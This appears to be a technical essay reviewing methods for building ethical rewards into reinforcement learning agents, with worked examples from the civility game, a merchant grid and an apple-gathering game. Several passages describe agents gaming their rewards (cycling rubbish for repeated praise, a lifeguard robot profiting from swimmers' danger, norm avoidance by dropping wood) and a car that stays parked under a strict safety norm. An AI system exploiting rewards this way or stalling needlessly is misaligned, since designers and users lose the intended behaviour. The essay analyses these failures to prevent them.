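Neufeld's supervisor settles conflicts between norms before it issues any penalty. Suppose you are driving your dying child to hospital. You mustn't exceed the speed limit, but you ought to hurry, and the second norm takes priority. The supervisor treats speeding as compliant and doesn't penalise it. That seems right when the emergency isn't the driver's fault, but wrong when the agent caused the conflict, because without a penalty it has no reason to avoid such conflicts. Restraining bolts penalise each broken norm separately, so the agent receives a penalty whichever norm it obeys.

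The relative sizes of the penalties then matter. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) sets them by calculation instead of trial and error. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.) The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. It first finds every policy that is best under some set of positive penalties. It then picks the one that breaks the highest-ranked norm least, using the lower norms in turn to settle ties. Finally, it solves for the smallest penalties that make this policy the best one when the task reward is included.

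The researchers proved that an agent with these penalties follows the ranking if it learns an optimal policy. They also proved that, for any strict ranking, a policy that follows it exists. Without a ranking, they could guarantee that a policy exists that minimises violations of every norm at once only if every state has an action that is best for all the norms.

These policies minimise the discounted number of violations, so a late violation counts for less than an early one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single violation now counts as 1, while two violations ten and eleven steps from now count as 0.35 and 0.31, or 0.66 together. The policy with two violations is therefore preferred to the policy with one. AIhub's summary that norms "will be violated as little as possible" is slightly too generous, although it is accurate if the agent can avoid violations altogether.

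In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, keep out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. When only the norm against danger applied, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, so penalties can make an agent stall as well. When both norms applied, it crossed one dangerous area, avoided the next and arrived on time. The algorithm set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm needed the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already earned points at the market.

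The algorithm also calculated new penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 for the merchant that had to unload its goods when attacked. The researchers had earlier chosen 5 and 120 by hand. With the calculated penalties, the merchant again behaved as they intended.

In a third test, permission to take wood began only after fifteen steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban. The merchant needed no retraining when the permission began, because the method keeps separate estimates for each norm and can switch them on and off.

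Computing the two penalties for the sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even though the test involved only a merchant on a small grid.

A strict ranking also fails when every useful action carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always adds a small chance of a collision, so the car stays parked and ignores its passenger. No penalty for breaking a lower norm can change this, because lower norms matter in a strict ranking only when actions tie on the higher ones.

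Their 2026 method allows trade-offs. It trains agents with many combinations of penalties and gives each result a mark. The mark is the game score, as a share of the maximum, plus the compliance with each norm after that compliance is multiplied by a power of a number b. With b set at 10, the lower of two norms has a multiplier of 10 and the higher one 100, so a gain of one percentage point on the higher norm offsets a loss of ten on the lower. Raising b brings the method closer to a strict ranking. When the researchers raised it for one pair of norms, compliance with the higher norm barely improved, and violations of the lower one rose sharply.

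They also tested two norms in direct conflict. One forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts, and a higher-priority one obliged him to eat a ghost before his score reached 100, so the best he could do was eat exactly one. With proximal policy optimisation, a learning method that adjusts the policy directly, he failed to meet this duty in under 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game. With deep Q-learning and the same penalties, he failed to meet it in about 40% of games and won only 18%, so even well-chosen penalties are not much help if the agent can't learn the policy they favour.

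### A duty that stays unmet

The 2020 penalty function penalises an agent for an unmet obligation at every step on which the obligation's condition holds and the agent does anything other than the required action. Suppose a walker has a duty to report a broken street lamp, with a penalty of 1, and the nearest phone is five steps away. Even if the walker goes straight there, exactly as the designer wants, R_N records a violation at each of the five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.10.

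Penalising only the first violation doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can then keep breaking the norm without further penalty. Restraining bolts have a related difficulty, since an automaton stays in its final state once it gets there. Without a correction, the merchant would keep receiving the penalty after it left the first dangerous area, so it would have no reason to avoid the second.

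Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan solved this by resetting the automaton after each violation. Where the reset leaves it depends on the kind of norm:

| Kind of norm | Example | When the agent pays | Automaton returns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Take no wood from trees | At each violation | Its starting state |
| Achievement | Reach the market before sunset | When the deadline passes | Its starting state |
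| Maintenance | Keep the lamp lit until sunrise | At every step on which the lamp is out | The state it was in just before |

A penalty at every step is right for the lamp-keeper, because each moment of darkness is a further failure. For the walker who has to report the broken street lamp, the designer should write an achievement norm with a deadline. The walker then receives no penalty while walking to the phone, and only one if it never reports the lamp.

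But a deadline makes the norm harder to learn, because the penalty may come long after the choices that led to it. When the 2026 researchers trained a Pac-Man agent on images of the screen, it learned the duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, but training failed when they combined that duty with the ban on eating ghosts. They blamed the delay, since the penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100.

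### Norm avoidance

An agent can also keep R_N at zero by acting so that a norm no longer applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects rewards in a way its designer didn't intend.

The merchant's wood exception has a loophole. The merchant may take wood only if it is carrying none. If the reward for extracting wood exceeded the penalty for dropping it, the merchant could take some, drop it beside the tree and take more. It would never be carrying wood when it used the axe, so it could strip the forest with a V_N of zero. In the tests it took wood only once, but the task reward on that map also penalised it for unloading goods anywhere except at the market, which discouraged the trick.

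Avoidance is hard to define because designers want some of it. In the civility game, a walker that waits for the street to clear before pushing the rubbish aside has also made sure that the norm doesn't apply. This wouldn't count as cheating, because the norm exists to protect people and there is nobody left to hit. Dropping the wood, however, does nothing for the trees that the ban on taking wood presumably exists to protect.

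Alcaraz tested several remedies in settings that differ in three respects. The first is whether the agent or something external makes the norm lapse. An agent that merely benefits from a change in its surroundings seems to have done nothing wrong. The second is whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying fully, in which case it had less excuse for getting round the norm. The third is whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by making the norm lapse. If so, the lapse may be a side effect of legitimate work, and a remedy that punished every lapse the agent caused would punish that work too.

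The third case can be awkward, as the merchant shows. A designer could close the loophole with another violation formula that penalises the merchant for dropping wood away from the market and then taking more. But a merchant under attack has a duty to unload its goods. If it surrenders its wood to the bandits and later takes wood from another tree, the new formula would penalise it for having done its duty. The designer could add an exception for attacks, but that would give a merchant that wanted more wood a reason to seek out bandits.

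## Writing the reward for admirable actions

The evaluative reward uses only the positive scores from the evaluation function E. In 2020, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defined it as the larger of zero and the score:

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(s, a))

Here E(s, a) is the score of action a under the conditions that hold in state s. Suppose a walker has four ways of dealing with the rubbish in front of it:

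| Action | Score E | R_E |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the bin | 1 | 1 |
| Push it onto the grass | 0 | 0 |
| Push it in front of a neighbour's door | −0.2 | 0 |
| Throw it at the other walker | −1 | 0 |

R_E gives zero for throwing the rubbish at someone because the normative reward already penalises it. Including the score of −1 in R_E would penalise the walker twice for one wrong.

With this formula, a designer only has to score the actions they consider praiseworthy, since every other action receives zero. In the civility game, the only action that needs a score is using the bin. But the agent gets no reward for good deeds the designer didn't think of, such as helping a pedestrian who has fallen over.

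The formula also gives zero to actions that are blameworthy but permitted. When the researchers restated the definition in 2022, they said they didn't want to restrict the agent's choices further. This is reasonable, because an agent is hardly free to choose an action that always loses points. But the zero reward means that some of the designer's judgements have no effect. In the table, the grass and the neighbour's door earn the same reward, so if the door is one step closer, the walker will block it every time.

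To protect the neighbour, a designer could write a norm with a small penalty, but that would forbid an action that is merely inconsiderate. Letting R_E fall below zero would keep the action permitted, but then, ignoring discounting, the reward for one trip to the bin would cancel out the negative rewards for five blocked doors.

### Paying for the same good deed again and again

R_E rewards an action each time the agent performs it, whether or not the world ends up any better. Suppose binning a piece of rubbish earns 1, dropping rubbish is permitted and the discount factor is 0.9. A walker that bins one piece and moves on collects 1. Another walker bins the piece, takes it out and drops it, then bins it again, and carries on like this forever. It earns 1 on every second step:

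1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The street is no cleaner than if the walker had stopped after the first trip. Yet V_E is more than five times as high as it would be after that one trip. V_N is zero, because dropping rubbish breaks no norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy praiseworthy if it reaches the highest possible V_E, so the endless cycle is praiseworthy and binning the rubbish once is not. Their civility game makes this problem easy to miss, because it has only one piece of rubbish and no action for picking things up.

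An agent can also create opportunities for good deeds without undoing its earlier ones. A lifeguard robot that earns a reward for every rescue benefits when swimmers get into trouble. It might lead them into deep water or fail to warn them about a current. The failure to warn is harder to detect, because the robot does nothing until it performs a faultless rescue.

Three changes to the rewards would stop the walker from profiting by its cycle:

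| Reward design | Bins the rubbish once | Keeps dropping and binning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every binning | 1 | 5.26 |
| 1 for each piece, once only, if the walker didn't drop it | 1 | 1 |
| The reduction in the number of pieces on the street | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 for every binning, and a penalty of 1 for dropping | 1 | 0.53 |

**Rewarding each piece only once** makes the cycle pointless, and any task penalty for wasted steps makes it a loss. But the reward can depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to record which pieces still qualify. A yes-or-no record for each of ten pieces multiplies the number of states by 1,024. The walker can still exploit the rule by leaving the lid of the bin open. If the wind scatters what other people put in, the walker can earn 1 for each of those pieces, because it didn't drop them and hasn't yet been rewarded for them.

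**Rewarding net improvement** closes that loophole, because the walker loses a point whenever it drops a piece. Binning gives +1 and dropping gives −1, so the cycle is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The walker also loses a point when a stranger drops something. This doesn't change the best policy for a walker that has no influence over strangers, since every policy loses the same point, but V_E no longer reflects only what the walker did. R_E can also become negative, which its definition rules out. The designer could keep it at zero or above by rewarding the walker only when the number of pieces falls below its lowest level so far. But once the street had been completely clean, the walker would never be rewarded again, even for binning rubbish that strangers dropped later.

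Forbidding the walker to drop rubbish moves the loss into the normative reward. After the first trip to the bin, each new cycle starts with a penalty of 1 and earns 1 a step later, discounted to 0.9, so every cycle loses only 0.1. If the designer later raises the reward for binning to 2, each cycle gains 0.8 and the walker starts littering again. For a cycle of this length, the penalty has to be larger than the discount factor times the reward.

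The researchers call a policy ethical if it breaks no norm and is as praiseworthy as possible. With this norm in place, no policy meets both conditions, because the highest V_E is still 5.26 and the walker can reach it only by dropping rubbish. The researchers' guarantees, however, depend on an ethical policy existing. Combining the norm with a single reward for each piece of rubbish solves this, because dropping rubbish then adds nothing to V_E.

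### Praise from human teachers

A designer might avoid these calculations by letting people watch the agent and reward it as they see fit. The designer would probably expect a person to stop praising a walker that kept emptying the bin. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested a similar approach in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by asking people to train virtual dogs.

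Each dog had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden that the dog had to avoid. After each move, the teacher responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats).

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Most rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the garden. The researchers then looked for loops that would bring a dog back to where it started with more reward than punishment. One loop went up the path and back down through the garden. On average, people's responses to its six moves added up to +1.20. A dog maximising its reward would therefore have kept walking in loops and never gone home.

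The researchers also asked the teachers whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of scolding and praise to nothing at all. Of the 39 teachers, 36 had created at least one loop that contained no punishment or that their own answers implied a dog would enjoy, so they weren't just misjudging the scale. About two-fifths of the teachers rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have collected praise by walking back and forth between two tiles.

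Perhaps teachers give too much praise at first and reduce it once the dog has learned. In another experiment, 37 people trained one dog whose behaviour improved over several days according to a fixed script. When it walked the six-step loop on the last day, it still received +0.67 on average. A longer version with 41 people included seven days of perfect behaviour. By then, the average for the loop was no longer clearly different from zero, but the teachers still rewarded the correct steps along the way.

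The third set of experiments used dogs that actually learned. In the first of these, Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to six learning programs. Four programs were designed to maximise reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence of what the teacher wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but people could teach only the latter two to go into the house, while the reward-maximising dogs stayed outside collecting praise.

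The teachers rewarded correct steps about as generously whether or not the dog was exploiting them. Yet in simulations, all the reward-maximising programs learned the task from an artificial teacher that punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, and gave a large reward only for entering the house.

The experiments suggest that people use praise to comment on an action and expect the learner to understand it that way. However, walking home isn't a moral task, and people might be more suspicious of an agent that made a show of its good deeds. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports similar evidence for blame. People expected a punishment that cost the offender nothing to work as well as a costly one, provided it conveyed a message.

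A designer can therefore collect human judgements for E, but still has to decide separately when R_E should give a reward. For example, 1 may be an excellent answer when someone is asked how praiseworthy it is to bin a piece of rubbish, but the walker shouldn't necessarily receive 1 every time.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers encountered the problem of loops long before they applied reinforcement learning to ethics. They often add small rewards to help an agent learn a difficult task, a technique called reward shaping. In 1998, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting the bonus.

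Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids such mistakes. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A loop can't generate a profit, because the agent has to give back what it gained when it returns to a state with a lower potential. To see this, add up the discounted bonuses from the starting state s₀:

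[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The second bracket subtracts the γΦ(s₁) that the first one adds. Every later term cancels in the same way, so if the potential stays within fixed limits and the agent never stops, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the task ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, which leaves the same total. This total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy receives the same bonus overall, and the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it.

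This sounds like a fourth way to repair R_E. Suppose the designer sets the potential to minus the number of pieces of rubbish on the street, with a discount factor of 0.9 and one piece on the street at the start:

| What the walker does | Bonus at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Bins the piece once | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 |
| Keeps binning and dropping it | 1, −0.9, 1, −0.9, … | 1 |
| Leaves it on the street | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, … | 1 |

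The cycle no longer earns a larger bonus than binning the rubbish once, but every other behaviour now earns the same total bonus too. A walker that ignores the rubbish receives a small bonus at every step, and these add up to exactly what it would have received for cleaning up. If its task reward favours throwing the rubbish aside, it will still do so.

The reward for net improvement looks almost identical but leaves out the factor γ. This gives the walker a reason to act, because binning the rubbish earns 1 and ignoring it earns nothing. In effect, the walker loses 0.1 for every step that a piece stays on the street.

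Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The designer of a moral reward has to accept this risk. The reward is meant to make the agent do something that its task reward alone wouldn't, and a bonus that is guaranteed not to change the best policy can't achieve that.

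The bonus can help an agent learn faster. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as one without it that starts with the potentials built into its table of estimates. The potentials are therefore like first guesses, which experience later corrects.

First guesses are useful when an admirable action takes many steps. If the bin is ten cells away, a walker that learns by trial and error may rarely reach it and discover the reward. The designer can keep R_E as it is and add a potential that rises as the rubbish gets closer to the bin. This rewards progress along the way without creating new loops that earn extra reward. R_E itself still needs one of the other repairs.

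### Can ordinary behaviour reveal what is admirable?

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) derive bonuses and penalties from records of what people do, instead of having the designer decide which actions deserve a reward. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people's goals are. A designer building a shopping robot could then use records of people walking around town, without listing every situation in which the robot should help someone.

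Their method, called ethics shaping, first estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state. It then compares this with how likely the agent is to take the action:

- If people almost never take the action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty.
- If people usually take the action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a bonus.
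- Otherwise, it receives neither.

The designer chooses the thresholds for "almost never" and "usually". The size of the bonus or penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, here the agent's and people's. The bonus therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more like people, and reaches zero once the agent takes the action as often as they do. This limits repeated bonuses, although that wasn't the purpose of the design.

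In one test, a robot had to cross a room, laid out as a ten-by-ten grid, to fetch milk. There were 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's cell comforted it, but moving onto a quiet baby's cell hurt it. The task reward was 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happened to the babies. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more. It also comforted more than the simulated people whose behaviour it had learned from, because it planned a route past several crying babies, while they reacted only to babies next to them.

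Two driving tests gave similar results. In one, the agent hit far fewer injured cats without a significant increase in collisions. In the other, it rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic, though its driving score fell slightly.

But the people in these tests were simulated. Wu and Lin generated the behaviour in the milk test from random walks with ethical rules, including a 95% chance of comforting a crying baby nearby, so helping was common by design. Many admirable actions are rare, which is part of the reason people admire them.

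Suppose only 2% of people put rubbish they find in the bin, and the other 98% throw it aside. The designer sets the threshold for "almost never" at 5% and the one for "usually" at 80%. A walker that is still learning does each half the time. The divergence between its behaviour and people's is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98) ≈ 1.27.

With both scaling factors at 1, the walker receives a penalty of 1.27 whenever it uses the bin and a bonus of 1.27 whenever it throws the rubbish aside. The method treats the admirable action as a violation because it is unusual. Lowering the threshold for "almost never" to 1% would remove the penalty but not the bonus.

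Even if everyone used the bin, their behaviour wouldn't show whether using it was a duty or just admirable. If it is admirable, using the bin earns 1 and throwing rubbish aside earns 0, and this reward belongs in R_E. If it is a duty, using the bin earns 0 and throwing rubbish aside is penalised by 1, which belongs in R_N. For someone facing a single choice between the two, the bin is better by exactly 1 in both cases, so both sets of rewards predict the same choice.

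Asking people for their judgements provides more information than watching them. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research published before January 2024 and listed 13 papers that used the values of human experts. But some of the work on learning human norms seemed to them to be more about preferences than ethics, such as a robot chef that learned to cook meals its owner would like.

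A designer who wants to learn an evaluative reward therefore has to ask people more than which of two actions they prefer. Someone may prefer a walker that uses the bin because they admire it, because they think it has a duty to, or because they live on that street. The designer can help separate duty from admiration by asking whether they would blame a walker that threw the rubbish aside, and help remove personal interest by asking about a street they will never visit.

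## Adding both rewards to the agent's own goal with one weight

Once R_N and R_E are ready, the designer has to combine them with the task reward. The simplest way is to add the two moral rewards, multiply the sum by an ethical weight, w_e, and add the result to the individual reward:

R = R_0 + w_e(R_N + R_E)

Values combine in the same way, so a policy is worth V_0 + w_e(V_N + V_E) to the agent. The part in brackets is the policy's ethical value.

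Other researchers had already trained agents on weighted sums of task and moral rewards, but they had to tune the numbers by hand. In 2021 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wrote that they knew of no approach that guaranteed in theory that the agent would learn to behave ethically. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, offered such a guarantee for a single agent.

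They call a policy ethical if it reaches the highest possible V_N and the highest possible V_E at once. Their method computes the smallest w_e for which every best policy is ethical and does as well on R_0 as any ethical policy can. For example, two policies might both be ethical because the agent takes the rubbish straight to the bin, but the agent should learn the one in which it then hurries to its destination rather than dawdling.

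In theory, any weight larger than the minimum leads to the same best policies. In practice, the researchers kept the weight small to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. In later work they added that a very large weight can make an agent neglect its own task.

### Finding the weight in the civility game

In the 2021 version of the game, the walker receives 20 on the step that reaches its destination and −1 on every other step. R_E is 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin, and R_N is −10 for hitting the other walker with the rubbish. The discount factor is 0.7. The other walker moves forward on every step except the first, when it has a 50% chance of standing still.

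Three policies matter:

| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Best when w_e is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | 0 | Below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 1.2 | Between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

We can reconstruct what each walker does from the values. The unethical walker arrives on the fourth step, since −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67. Its V_N of −5 is consistent with a throw on the first step that has a 50% chance of hitting someone. The ethical walker bins the rubbish on the fifth step, which earns 0.2401 × 10 = 2.4, and arrives on the sixth.

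The regimented walker obeys the norm, but its V_E isn't zero. Its values are the averages of two walks. In one, it arrives on the fifth step without using the bin, which gives a V_0 of 2.27. In the other, it does what the ethical walker does. So it apparently throws the rubbish aside when the other walker's position allows it, and otherwise goes to the bin, presumably because no permitted alternative is quicker.

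The first of the algorithm's three steps is to compute the **convex hull**, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. A policy can be outside the hull even if no other policy beats it on both rewards. For example, a fourth walker with a V_0 of 2 and an ethical value of 0 would be faster than the regimented walker and better behaved than the unethical one. Its total would be 2 at every weight. But no weight would make an agent learn this policy, because the unethical walker's total is higher at every weight below 0.52 and the regimented walker's is higher at every weight above that.

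The researchers adapted Convex Hull Value Iteration to find the hull. Ordinary value iteration calculates the best value of each state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that can follow. The convex hull version keeps a set of candidate values for each state and discards those that no weight could make best. The researchers fix the weight of R_0 at 1 and consider only positive values of w_e, so they need just part of the hull, which saves time.

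The second step is to pick the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical values, here the ethical policy (2.4) and the regimented one (1.2). The algorithm can ignore the rest because each policy's total is a straight line when plotted against w_e. It starts at V_0 and its slope is the policy's ethical value:

| w_e | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
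| 0.5 | 2.17 | 2.03 | 1.79 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.03 |
| 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 2.63 | 2.99 |

As w_e grows, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so the last line that the ethical policy's line has to overtake is the second steepest on the hull.

The third step is to solve one inequality for that last overtaking:

0.59 + 2.4w_e > 1.43 + 1.2w_e

This gives 1.2w_e > 0.84, or w_e > 0.7. The earlier switch is from the unethical to the regimented policy. It happens where 4.67 − 5w_e = 1.43 + 1.2w_e, so w_e = 3.24/6.2, or about 0.52. If the agent can start in several states, the algorithm solves the inequality for each and keeps the largest answer.

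The second policy has to come from the hull, not from all possible policies. Suppose some walker had a V_0 of 0.6 and an ethical value of 2.3. Its ethical value would be the closest to the ethical walker's, and comparing the two would give a threshold of 0.1. But at that weight, the best policy is still to throw the rubbish at once.

When w_e is exactly 0.7, the ethical and regimented policies tie at 2.27, so the researchers set it to 0.71. They trained the walker with Q-learning for 5,000 rounds. Its values settled in fewer than 1,500 rounds at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for ethics, matching the ethical policy. The researchers acknowledge that this was bound to happen, so the run is more of an illustration than a test. At 0.71, the ethical policy's total exceeds the regimented one's by only about 0.01. Q-learning can detect such a difference in a small game, but a less exact method might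 not.

### What the weight measures

The threshold of 0.7 also follows from a single choice. On the fifth step, a walker that has thrown the rubbish aside arrives and receives 20. A walker that uses the bin receives −1 and 10w_e on that step, and 20 on the next, which discounting reduces to 14. Using the bin is better if 13 + 10w_e is more than 20, so w_e has to exceed 0.7.

If the reward for arriving were 40 instead of 20, the same comparison would give an ethical weight of 1.3. Civility would be no more important, but the walker would lose more by being late. The ethical weight therefore measures how much the task rewards the agent for departing from the ethical policy, and a designer who changes the task has to recompute it.

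The weight also depends on the units of the moral rewards. In 2022 the researchers reduced the rewards for binning and hitting to 1 and −1. This made all the ethical values ten times smaller, so the threshold rose tenfold to 7. They chose a weight of 7.1, but they still give it as 0.71 in their account of the training run, evidently left over from 2021. With the smaller rewards, a weight of 0.71 makes the unethical policy worth about 4.3 and the ethical one about 0.8, so the walker would learn to throw rubbish at people.

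### Why a large enough weight exists

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a suitable weight always exists if the environment is finite and has at least one ethical policy. The proof compares the best ethical policy with each of its rivals. An ethical policy has the highest V_N and the highest V_E, so any policy that falls short on either has a lower ethical value. It may still have a higher V_0. The two policies tie when

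w_e = (the rival's advantage in V_0) / (its shortfall in ethical value)

For the regimented walker this weight is 0.84/1.2 = 0.7, and for the unethical one it is 4.08/7.4, or about 0.55. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so one of these weights is the largest. With any weight above the largest, no rival can win and only the ethical policies remain. They all have the same ethical value, so the weighted ethical reward adds the same amount to each, and the one with the highest V_0 scores highest overall.

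The proof requires a finite number of policies. Suppose a car can exceed a safe speed by any amount x, and by doing so gains x on its task and loses x² in ethical value. Speeding increases the weighted total whenever x is greater than w_e·x², which means x is below 1/w_e. However large the designer makes the weight w_e, the car still gains by speeding a little. A designer could avoid this by letting the car choose only from a finite list of speeds, or by making even the smallest excess reduce ethical value by a fixed amount.

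The other assumption is that an ethical policy exists. The researchers compare it to the maxim "ought implies can", since an agent can't behave ethically unless ethical behaviour is possible. The assumption is demanding because an ethical policy must obey every norm and also match the highest V_E of any policy, including policies that break norms, so doing as much good as the norms allow may not be enough.

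The civility game meets this condition because the quickest way to the bin doesn't involve hitting anyone. If the layout let a walker bin the rubbish on the fourth step by pushing it through the other walker, doing so would earn a V_E of 3.43, while going round would still earn 2.4. No policy would then have both the highest V_N and the highest V_E, and a policy that maximised their sum might accept less of one to get more of the other.

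In their first version, in 2020, the researchers required an ethical policy to break no norms, so its V_N had to be zero. The formal definition in their second version, in 2021, requires only the highest V_N that any policy can reach, although the text still describes an ethical policy as one that abides by all the norms. The two definitions agree whenever the agent can avoid every violation, as the walker can.

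The 2020 and 2021 definitions differ when some violation is unavoidable. Suppose the street is so narrow that every way of clearing the rubbish has at least a 10% chance of hitting someone on the first step. The highest possible V_N is then −1. No policy is ethical under the 2020 definition, but a policy with a V_N of −1 can be ethical under the 2021 definition, and the algorithm will find a weight that makes the agent learn it. This is useful if the agent has to do something, but the designer can no longer infer that an "ethical" policy hurts nobody. It would be sensible to check the final policy's V_N as well as whether the algorithm has found a weight.

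### Several agents

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. Game theorists call a set of policies a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A policy is dominant if it is best for an agent whatever the others do, so an agent with a dominant policy doesn't have to predict the others' behaviour.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the method to several agents. Its theorem applies if every agent has a policy that reaches its highest V_N and V_E whatever the other agents do, and that does best on the agent's own task among such policies. Some weight then makes all these policies dominant.

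To compute the weight, the researchers first work out an ethical policy for each agent separately. Then they run the single-agent algorithm for one agent at a time, assuming that all the others follow their ethical policies. They use the largest resulting weight for every agent.

This procedure tests each agent only alongside others that behave ethically, so it works only if a weight that keeps an agent ethical in that setting also does so when the others misbehave. The researchers have in mind situations in which a few agents can do all the good that is needed. For example, if several people are walking past a pond in which a child is drowning, one rescuer is enough. They reason that an agent needs the strongest incentive when the others are already behaving ethically, so a weight that works then works in every other case.

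They tried the method on a version of the Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples. Two agents move around a grid of four cells by three, where apples grow in three of the cells. Each needs ten apples to survive, but if both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. The researchers added a donation box, from which either agent can take apples, to represent the moral value of beneficence. The rewards for each agent are:

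- **Individual:** −1 for every step on which it has fewer than ten apples, 1 for gathering an apple and −1 for donating one.
- **Normative:** −1 for taking from the box when it already has at least ten apples.
- **Evaluative:** 0.7 for donating when it has more than ten apples and the box isn't full.

When the box could hold five apples, the efficient agent needed a weight of 1.6 and the other agent 2.6, so the researchers used 2.6 for both. They repeated the calculation for a smaller and a larger box. The agents then trained independently with Q-learning for 60,000 rounds of 1,500 steps. The results below are averages over 50 test runs of 400 steps. The Gini ratio measures inequality, from 0 if both agents have the same number of apples to 1 if one agent has them all.

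| Training | w_e | Less efficient agent's apples | Efficient agent's apples | Runs in which both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Box holds 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% | 0.08 |

The efficient agent learned to secure its own ten apples and then donate until the box was full. The less efficient agent took apples from the box until it had enough, and later donated too. Even a box that held only one apple kept both alive, because the less efficient agent repeatedly emptied it. Once the box was full and both were safe, the agents went back to gathering for themselves.

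These are good results, but the game doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Like the walker that keeps dropping and binning the same piece of rubbish, an agent with plenty of apples can raise its V_E by repeatedly taking an apple from a full box and giving it back. This breaks a norm each time, so no policy reaches both maxima. The agents had no reason to exploit the cycle, because each round loses 1 and gains only 0.56 after discounting.

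This matters because the researchers say that a designer needn't worry about the scale of either moral reward. They say, for example, that raising the reward for donating from 0.7 to 2.34 would lead to exactly the same ethical behaviour. But with the game's discount factor of 0.8, each cycle would then bring a penalty of 1 and a reward worth 1.87, so an agent with a large ethical weight would do best by taking apples it didn't need in order to donate them again. The proof about scale is valid only if the theorem's condition holds, which it doesn't in this case.

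The game was also very small. The researchers kept it to 18,432 states by recording each agent's apples only in rough categories, such as "none" or "more than enough". With exact counts, there would have been over five million states. Even so, computing the weight took an hour for each version of the game, and training took a day.

The researchers also trained agents that ranked the ethical reward above the individual one, without a weight. Both agents survived, though the efficient one ended up with about five fewer apples than with the weighted reward. The researchers prefer a single reward partly because other people may train the agents, and a designer can't force those people to use an algorithm that puts ethics first.

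### Larger games without the guarantee

Convex Hull Value Iteration and Q-learning both become impractical as the number of states grows. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replaced them with neural networks. They used a 16-by-32 map with five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent could see only a nine-by-nine area and needed 15 apples to survive. The agents shared a donation box with room for ten apples.

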